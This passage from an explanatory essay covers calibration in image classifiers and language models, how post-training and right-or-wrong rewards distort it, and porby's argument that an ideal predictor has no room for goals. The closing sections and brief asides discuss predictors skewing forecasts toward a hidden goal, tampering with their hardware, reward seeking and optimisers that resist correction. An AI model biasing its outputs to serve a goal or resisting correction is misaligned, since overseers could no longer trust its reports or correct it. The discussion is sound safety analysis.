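The cause seemed to be overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident. Each image has a single label, so assigning that label a probability of 100% minimizes training loss even if the image is ambiguous. Late in the training of a similar ResNet, the probabilities it gave for test images got worse, as measured by log loss, even though its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%.

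Mukhoti and colleagues traced this process in a 50-layer ResNet trained for 350 passes (epochs) over the ten-class version of the dataset. Log loss on the test images began to rise after epoch 150. The whole increase came from misclassified images, since loss on the others continued to fall. The network was becoming more confident on all images, including those it misclassified, which Mukhoti and colleagues attribute to growing weights. Log loss on the training images approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and larger weights enlarge all the logits.

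In these two experiments, longer training also meant more repetition. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, separated the effects of training length and repetition using a synthetic dataset of five million images. They trained some networks to tell cars from trucks on the same 10,000 images, each shown 100 times, and others on a million different images, each shown once. With fresh images, the ECE on test images stayed at or below about 5%. With repeated images, the networks were well calibrated at first, but their ECE then rose until it was close to their error rate. A classifier that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so by the end these networks' confidence gave users almost no information.

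On the training images, the ECE stayed near zero throughout. Carrell and colleagues propose that the gap between test and training ECE is never larger than the gap between test and training error rates. The pattern held for several architectures, but they have no proof of it. The proposal implies that a network that sees each example only once should be well calibrated, and it fits Błasiok and colleagues' explanation of the difference between older image classifiers and current models.

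*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were trained repeatedly on fixed samples of web text, as developers might do when they run short of new text. The models' loss on text outside the sample reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss continued to fall. Larger models reached the minimum sooner. Averaging the logits of independently trained models lowered the loss and made the later rise smaller, so part of the rise comes from errors that differ from run to run.

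Repeating even a small share of the training data can raise a model's loss. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied only the number of repeats. A moderately large set of documents repeated many times did the most harm. A tiny set repeated many times did less, as did a larger set repeated only a few times. At the largest scale tested, a run without repetition would need about two-thirds of the compute to match the loss of the worst setting.

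A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration, but *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) measures calibration directly. Its experiments trained existing language models on materials science and varied the share of facts that appear only once in the data. After one epoch, the expected calibration error was about the same regardless of this share. After three or five epochs, the error rose with the share, so repeated training hurt calibration most where the model had the least evidence. The experiments estimated confidence from how often each answer appeared in 16 attempts. This measure is coarse, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

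Language models can also give better answers while their probabilities get worse. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained for many epochs on long written-out solutions. Its loss on unseen solutions rose substantially, but its accuracy on reasoning tests kept improving. An engineer who selects models by accuracy would keep the overfitted one.

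### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised a simple repair. A network computes a logit zₖ for each possible answer and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on data kept out of training. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident. For a yes/no question, T = 2 changes 99% to 91% and 90% to 75%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

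Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible method with a separate factor for each class did no better, and its factors were nearly equal. Most of the measured miscalibration was therefore uniform overconfidence.

Several kinds of bias remain whatever the value of T. If a forecaster says 50% wherever the true chance of rain is 40%, the logit is zero, and dividing it by T changes nothing. If a model is too confident about medicine and not confident enough about history, a single T can only be a compromise between the two corrections. Grouping loss also remains, as it does after any relabelling, and the bank model would still be slanted towards closing a branch.

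A temperature that suits one subject can fail on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving every token its own temperature and an amount to add to its logit, both trained along with the model. Adding to a logit can correct the forecaster who says 50% instead of 40%, but it cannot separate two cases that the model represents identically.

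### Inputs unlike the training data

A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a predictor receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Low training loss guarantees nothing about predictions on such inputs, and experiments show that calibration deteriorates. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean images and tested them on images damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They compared ordinary networks against networks adjusted by temperature scaling, which was fitted on clean images, and against ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

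| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the damaged test sets exceeded. Temperature scaling helped, but much less as the damage became more severe. In a test on online ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input features with random values, and temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

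Doubling the width of a single network did not reproduce the advantage of ensembles, so extra capacity does not explain it. The advantage more likely arises because networks trained from different starting points give similar predictions on familiar images but different predictions on strange ones, which makes their average less confident on the strange images. If so, each network's overconfidence on strange images is partly due to chance in its own training run.

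### Rare events

Many of the sentences people write have never been written before. Testing how well language models estimate the probabilities of rare sentences requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn, so that they could compute the true probabilities. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

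On average, the new models gave the test sentences too little probability. This was inevitable, because the average shortfall on a log scale is the KL divergence, which is positive for every imperfect predictor. The shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences, which is the more informative result. Length may explain some of the difference, since longer sentences are usually less probable and the errors on their tokens add up.

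LeBrun and colleagues altered the test sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, and found that the model gave too much probability to the heavily altered ones. The missing probability did not go to the most common sentences. When they trained the model on fresh sentences in every round, up to 30 million in total, the error fell and then levelled off.

Those models were small by current standards, but a later study suggests that size alone does not solve the problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, the average log loss it would have on text it generates. The two are equal if the model's probabilities are correct. When the models continued Wikipedia articles, stories or computer programs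 for up to 1,024 tokens, their entropy rose well above their log loss, meaning that their text became too random as it went on. On prose, this gap was almost as large for large models as for small ones.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of rare tokens. A language model has to give some probability to things it saw only once in training. If it happens to generate one of them, it has to continue from a context it barely knows, and the text goes off course. Suppose that the frequency of the item of rank i is proportional to 1/i^α. After m training examples, the chance of generating an item seen exactly once is then proportional to

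m^(1/α − 1).

For code, they measured α ≈ 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so ten times as much data cuts this chance by about half. For stories, α ≈ 1.1 gives −0.10, so ten times as much data cuts it by only a fifth. The exponents they measured across model sizes were similar, between about −0.13 and 0 for prose and between −0.35 and −0.2 for code. The agreement rests on only three datasets, and most of the models were trained on secret data, so they differed in more than size.

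### Size and architecture

When Guo and colleagues made ResNets deeper or wider, the error rate fell but the ECE grew substantially. The result suggested that improving accuracy would steadily worsen calibration, though they did not claim to have shown that capacity was the cause.

Minderer and colleagues tested that prediction on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate designs, including the Vision Transformer, were among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on damaged ones. The amount of data used in early training made little difference. For one ResNet design, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% when early training used 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. They then trained all three versions further on the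 same ImageNet images, so the experiment does not show how training on only the 300 million images would affect calibration.

They conclude that architecture is a major influence on calibration. Their evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with repeated images, because model families differ in training methods as well as design.

For language models, size now seems to matter little to calibration on single tokens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports how much a fitted correction to the whole next-token distribution lowers the loss of public base models. The Pythia models are a good comparison because they share a training dataset and range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The correction lowered their loss by 0.0004% to 0.044%. The largest model improved most, in line with the old finding, but even that improvement was tiny. A better correction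 might lower the loss further, so these figures are lower limits. Nakkiran and colleagues also found no significant effect of size on the calibration of base models' answers.

These results are compatible with the poor calibration that Cao and colleagues found in long texts. Correcting each prediction may reduce the loss on human text very little, while small errors still build up when a model generates a thousand tokens from its own output.

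### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's output layer can limit which probabilities the model can produce. For each context, the model computes a vector h of D numbers. Each of the V tokens in its vocabulary has a fixed vector w of the same length, and the token's logit is the dot product of w and h. D is usually a few thousand, and V is often much larger.

A model's log probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that this table has a rank of at most D + 1, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most D + 1 basic rows. If the true table has a higher rank, no amount of training will reproduce it. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) credits its discovery to Yang and colleagues (2018).

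Relations between words can tighten the limit. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) cites a finding that word analogies restrict the possible predictions even when D is large. Suppose that the vectors for "king" and "woman" add up to the same total as those for "man" and "queen". Then in every context,

p(king) × p(woman) = p(man) × p(queen).

Suppose the next word in a sentence is "king" or "woman" with a probability of 45% each, and "man" or "queen" with 5% each. The model cannot output these probabilities. Its best prediction is 25% for each word, which has an excess loss of 0.37 nats and gives "man" and "queen" five times their true probability.

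It is less clear how much the rank limit matters in practice. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models' predictions with the actual frequencies of next tokens in the training data. For a model with D = 2,560, the best predictions that the rank limit alone would allow were closer to those frequencies than the trained model's predictions were, so something other than the rank limit contributed to the model's error. However, a low-rank table can fit a limited sample of contexts more easily than all of English, so the limit may matter more outside the sample.

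The model can still rank any token first despite the bottleneck, so the bottleneck harms probabilities more than top answers. It may also slow learning. During training, the output layer compresses an error signal of V numbers into D numbers before passing it to the rest of the network, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes this compression as destructive. A narrow output layer could therefore add optimisation error to its approximation error.

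### Training choices

Since overconfidence often appears late in training, one remedy is to stop early. Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping when the ECE on separate validation images was lowest, which improved calibration but significantly raised the error rate. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that later training added little accuracy and a lot of calibration error, both in image classifiers and in language models answering multiple-choice questions. They continue training but penalise the model for moving too far from its early predictions.

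Longer training does not in itself harm calibration. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that ECE fell during pretraining on text from artificial grammars. Together with the car and truck experiment, this suggests that the harm comes from fitting a small dataset too closely.

Regularisation can limit how confident a model becomes. Guo and colleagues varied weight decay, which penalises large weights, and found that calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy therefore tends to leave it too low for the best calibration.

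Other remedies change the training target. Label smoothing gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other answers. For a yes/no question with ε = 0.1 and a true chance of 70%, the best report becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. For a certain event it is 90%, so a perfectly trained predictor would be underconfident. Label smoothing can still improve calibration when this bias offsets overconfidence from overfitting. Jin and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that it helps in fine-tuning language models, though the benefit may depend on model and vocabulary size.

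The focal loss that Mukhoti and colleagues recommend works similarly. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so training puts less weight on answers the network already gets right with confidence. They acknowledge that it is not a proper scoring rule in general. With γ = 1, a predictor minimizes its expected loss by reporting about 62% when the true chance is 70%.

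The errors that remain also depend on what a model learns first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares the word probabilities of many models at up to 20 points in training. The models pass through similar phases. A model whose training stopped while it relied mostly on word frequency would overestimate the probability of common words in contexts that call for rare ones. Because the phases are similar, models from different developers could share these errors, and averaging their predictions would not remove them.

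### Which errors have a consistent direction

Most of the causes push predictions in a typical direction.

| Cause | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Many passes over a small dataset | Too much confidence on new inputs |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Too much confidence |
| Too few examples of rare events | Too little probability for rare but valid text, too much for garbled text |
| Label smoothing or focal loss | Too little confidence |
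| Word analogies in a narrow output layer | Too much probability for words related to the likely ones |
| Random starting point and choice of training examples | Different in each run |

The typical errors depend on features of the prediction problem, such as how rare an event is or how often its training examples were repeated. Their effects can still be one-sided: a predictor that underestimates the probability of rare events will underestimate the risk of most disasters, and people who rely on it may buy too little insurance. But if rarity causes the error, the predictor should also underestimate the probability of equally rare good events. A predictor with a goal that involved insurance sales would make different errors on disasters than on good events of the same rarity.

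Errors that differ between training runs are harder to assess. They have no common direction across many networks, but in any single network each error shifts a prediction toward some outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) cannot show whether those errors happen to favour the same outcome.

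## Measurements of calibration in language models

Most of the experiments above train small networks under controlled conditions. Researchers have also measured calibration in general-purpose large language models. The results depend mainly on whether a model has had post-training.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) plots the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probability the model gave to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite the report as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write responses that human raters prefer, harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

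### Grouping answers by meaning

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a single token contains the whole answer, but the answer to an open question can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured what they call semantic calibration. They sampled 50 responses to each question from the model's own probabilities, reduced each response to a short answer, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. String matching was enough for most of the maths questions. For the rest, another language model extracted and compared the answers.

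The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if the most common answer is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used four datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions that its designers chose because earlier OpenAI models did poorly on them). Each prompt asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for the maths datasets only, step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

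Nearly all the base models, large and small, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on the competition maths questions show the contrast.

| Response style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, word or phrase | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
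| Base model, sentence | 1.7% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Base model, reasoning first | 23.0% | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| Post-trained, word or phrase | 94.1% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Post-trained, sentence | 49.0% | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Post-trained, reasoning first | 9.9% | 12.6% | 15.4% |

A model can have an error of 94% only if it gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. That row may exaggerate the problem, because Qwen models often reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for one word. Nakkiran and colleagues left out these long responses, so the remaining ones may be unusual. The errors of about 50% for full sentences are harder to dismiss.

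Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example conversations with ordinary log loss. DPO trains it on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

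These measurements check only the most common answer to each question, so a base model could appear calibrated while distorting the probabilities of less likely answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect base models to do worse on questions about popular misconceptions. If people often repeat a myth, a model that predicts their writing well will look overconfident about the facts.

### Why next-token training can calibrate meanings

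Log loss scores tokens, so it is not obvious why it produces calibration at the level of meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the theorem that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its predictions lowers its loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answers to a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its most likely answer to each question. But a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to make this correction through its next-token probabilities.

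Let p be the original probability of a possible next token, and let g be the probability that the finished response will fall in the largest group if the model writes that token. Multiplying the probability of every response in the group by w changes p to

p × (1 + (w − 1)g),

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities total 1. To bring a confidence of 70% down to 60%, w must be about 0.64. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1, and after rescaling the token's probability falls by 14%. If it is "Rome", g is 0 and the probability rises by a third. If it is "It's", which leaves the chance of a Paris answer at 70%, the probability stays the same and the model makes the correction on a later token.

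To apply the formula, the model needs g before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the right answer.

They prove that a small circuit can compute the correction once g is available, but they must assume that training removes any correction that is easy to learn. To test the whole argument, they attached small trainable add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained each add-on to output immediately the distribution of the model's final answers to school maths problems. The model tended to be well calibrated when the add-on's output was close to the real distribution. The test covered 15 combinations of model and response style on a single dataset, so some other feature of long reasoning could still explain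 both the add-on's accuracy and the model's calibration.

The mechanism also explains why step-by-step reasoning harms calibration. On a hard problem, a model usually cannot predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned first. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often lacked a large majority. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the model's confidence in the right answer is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition ones. Because the error changes sign with the difficulty of the problem, it looks more like a failure of self-prediction than a preference for particular answers.

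### Errors that build up in long texts

Errors have little room to accumulate in short answers. Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of text generated by models with the models' log loss on human text, and also tracked both quantities token by token. As the text went on, log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

During training, a model continues text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Cao and colleagues cite a theorem from 2020 that bounds the resulting drift. If the excess loss is ε per token, the gap between entropy and log loss at token t can grow roughly as √(εt). A text 100 times as long therefore allows ten times the drift, even if the model still predicts the next token of human text just as well.

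Scale does little to narrow the gap on prose. At the rate Cao and colleagues predict for stories, cutting the gap to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 improved somewhat faster with size than the older Llama 2 and Pythia. Cao and colleagues suspect that the text used late in the newer models' training was cleaner and less varied, but most developers do not publish enough detail to check.

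Assistants nevertheless write long, coherent documents. One reason is that developers lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. This reduces entropy but raises the log loss on human text, because the model gives too little probability to the unusual things people write. Post-training on instructions also reduced entropy and raised log loss. In the largest Qwen2.5 models, it pushed entropy below log loss, which means they went from being too random to being too certain.

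Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how random the text after it would be. If other models can predict this randomness accurately, the procedure makes entropy match log loss without raising the log loss. It is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

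### Why rewards for good answers are not proper scoring rules

Developers train many reasoning models with a right-or-wrong reward: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose that, given what the model can work out, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. If the model writes A with frequency r and B otherwise, its expected reward is

0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r.

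The expected reward is highest when r = 1. Writing A 60% of the time gives an average reward of 0.52, while writing it every time gives 0.6. This reward is equivalent to the linear score, whereas log loss would be lowest at r = 0.6.

Developers often penalize the model for moving far from the starting model, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence of the new model from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(expected reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, a calibrated probability of 60% becomes 92%.

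Human ratings depart further from a proper rule because raters reward style, tact and apparent certainty as well as truth. DPO uses a form of log loss, but it scores predictions of which of two responses someone preferred, so it is a proper rule for predicting preferences rather than facts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *The Alignment Paradox* that the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so training has no natural stopping point. If several raters judged the same pair and disagreed, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap. With one verdict per pair, training can push the model towards certainty, as it did with the image classifiers that memorised one label per image.

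After reinforcement learning, a model's probabilities describe how often it will write each answer and are no longer forecasts of what is true. It makes sense for an assistant to give its best answer every time, but its answer frequencies then do not measure its confidence. Accurate prediction does not explain this systematic bias towards well-rewarded responses, so the guarantees for proper scoring rules do not cover it. Whether reinforcement learning also teaches models to seek reward is a separate question that needs direct experiments.

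### More comparisons of base and post-trained models

Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. In every pair, the post-trained model had a higher calibration error than the base model and gave at least ten times as many wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more. The figures for the same models differ between their tables, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Confident right answers also became more common, which suggests that post-training raised confidence overall.

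Part of the change came from the chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. When Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models questions without this format, the models made fewer confident errors, but still several times as many as the base models.

They also followed a Llama model through post-training. Confident errors rose after supervised fine-tuning, and rose further after DPO and then after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The first rise fits poorly with the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning did little harm to calibration. The two studies used different training data and measures of confidence, which may explain the difference. It may also matter that log loss is proper only for the text a model trains on. If example conversations always contain confident, correct answers,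 a model can learn the confident tone and apply it to questions it cannot answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers. The models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. One would expect this bias from training on conversations in which the assistant rarely doubts its last message, though its consistent direction could equally look like self-interest from outside. Changing how the answer is presented reduces the bias without retraining.

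Other errors depend on how a question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (*Mapping from Meaning*, 2025) asked Llama 2 the same trivia and search questions in several paraphrases and measured how much of the variation in its answers came from the change of wording. On search questions, with two paraphrases and six answers to each, that share was about 26% for the base model and 32% for the chat version, compared with the 17% or so they expect from a model that ignores wording. The gap between the models shrank as the number of paraphrases grew, and both models are now old. Wording is a feature of the input that has no bearing on the correct answer, so errors that depend on it count as residual bias even when their direction appears arbitrary.

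### Adding a Brier term to the reward

If the reward causes the miscalibration, a different reward might prevent it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer followed by a numerical confidence q. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

a − (q − a)²,

which is the usual right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward works out to

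p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence is therefore q = p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with log loss brings this problem back. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would then score 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a wrong answer stated with zero confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with suitably scaled, bounded proper scoring rules, but log loss is unbounded.

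They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
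|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The right-or-wrong reward left a calibration error equal to the model's error rate on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as happens when a model reports near-certainty about everything. The Brier term removed most of this calibration error on familiar questions while barely reducing accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points, and when the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences often added up to more than 100%.

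The base model's error of 53% is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found, because they measured how often a model gives each answer, whereas Damani and colleagues prompted the model to write down its chance of being right as a number. A base model's training does little to teach it to match such a number to its actual chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues also tried a variant in which their model stated its confidence without first writing its usual analysis of its uncertainty, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3% to 9%. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 37% to 34%, so most of the improvement came from changing the reward. A separate classifier, trained afterwards to predict when that model was right, had an error of 7% on HotpotQA and 24% on other datasets, but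 it required running a second large model.

Researchers are still studying which rewards work best, as in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). *BaseCal* (2026) instead uses signals from the base model to recover calibrated confidence from the post-trained model's internal activations, without changing the reward. This method therefore needs no questions with known answers.

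### Calibrated models can still state falsehoods

Even a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes write false statements, as Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the model has no information about. A calibrated model gives each day a probability of about 1 in 365. Whatever date it writes will be wrong about 99.7% of the time, even though its probabilities are right given the information available.

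Their theorem connects writing answers with judging them. Take a question with a set V of valid answers and a much larger set E of plausible errors. A judge sees a valid answer half the time and a random error the other half, and has to say which it is. A language model can act as the judge by accepting every answer to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If this judge is wrong at a rate J, then

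rate of false answers ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ, the model's miscalibration at that threshold, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted answers and their true total probability.

The proof considers accepted and rejected answers separately. The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so the total probability of these errors is at least their share of E. If the model is calibrated, the rejected answers have the right total probability. Each valid answer among them has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound. For the unknown birthday, the model rejects every date, so J is one half and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%.

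For facts that follow no pattern, the share that appears exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share that never appears. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Cao and colleagues use the same statistic to explain why long texts go off course.

A post-trained model can avoid many of these errors by saying "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score this reply zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model does better by guessing. They propose penalising confident errors more than abstentions. For example, if a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is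 above 75%.

False statements are weak evidence of residual bias. A model that invents a birthday may have assigned the right probabilities to the possible dates and then sampled a wrong one. To show bias, an investigator has to find that the errors are more frequent than the model's probabilities imply, or that they tend to be in one direction.

### Measurements in 2026

Developers publish little that would allow this check on newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review was an illustration, not a full survey, but it suggests that developers did not make a practice of publishing calibration plots like those for GPT-4.

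Independent researchers can still ask a model to state its confidence. *BAS* (2026) reports calibration errors typically between 60% and 90% for five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, on the difficult questions of SimpleQA. A model that answers 20% of such questions correctly and always claims to be 95% sure would have an error of 75%, so the figures reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the models' overconfidence.

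Isotonic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, reduced the calibration errors to a few percent, and fairly small sets of questions were enough for most of the improvement. But if a model assigns the same confidence to a right answer and a wrong one, both will still have the same confidence after the correction, though it will be lower and better calibrated.

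## The argument that an accurate predictor has no room for goals

Most of the errors that researchers have measured seem to result from overfitting, scarce data or rewards for the wrong thing. Those measurements can't rule out a goal behind the remaining errors, so some writers on AI safety have tried to do so from first principles. They argue that a predictor that stated the true probabilities in every case could not pursue a goal, because it would have to state something else to do so.

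The pseudonymous author porby, who writes on AI safety forums, develops this argument, notably in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023). The argument has the following steps:

1. A predictor affects the world only through the probabilities it outputs.
2. An ideal predictor outputs the true probabilities given its input, so the input fixes the output.
3. To serve a further goal, the predictor would have to change its output on at least some inputs. Otherwise the goal would make no difference.
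4. Any changed output would differ from the true probabilities, and a set of changes that served the goal would be a systematic bias.
5. An ideal predictor has no bias, so it serves no further goal.

Suppose a loan applicant has a 4% chance of default. The bank's model could skew the decision toward closing a branch only by predicting some other number. If it predicts 4%, managers may still use the forecast as a reason to close the branch, but the model would have predicted 4% whatever the managers wanted.

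The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are open to doubt, as is whether any real predictor comes close to meeting them. Step 1 assumes that the program has no other influence, such as a way to tamper with the computer that runs it. Step 2 assumes a single correct answer, which may not exist when a prediction affects its own outcome. The argument also covers only behaviour. A predictor could represent a goal internally and still state the true probabilities everywhere, in which case the goal would have no effect.

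### Goal agnosticism

porby calls the property he hopes to find in predictors goal agnosticism, and defines it by two conditions:

- Nobody could correctly describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The best description of what it values mentions only which output goes with which input.
- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. By "negligible" he means something like the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash, far below 0.1%.

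He shows why both conditions are necessary with a machine that has a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it works towards the worst outcomes it can find. Its preferences all depend on the switch, so none are unconditional, but anyone who flips the switch at random has an even chance of disaster. A language model's prompt is like a switch with an astronomical number of positions, very few of which produce a capable and malicious planner. That rarity is reassuring only when prompts are chosen at random. porby accepts that anyone who sets up a strong predictor to output disastrous plans will get them, and he regards misuse as an extreme risk.

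Porby expects training on varied data to remove unconditional preferences. Suppose a predictor learns from records of both chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training corrects them. The preference remains only in its predictions of antichess. Each additional kind of player, author or program in the data rules out more unconditional preferences. A preference common to all the sources could survive, but he would not mind one that every human endorsed.

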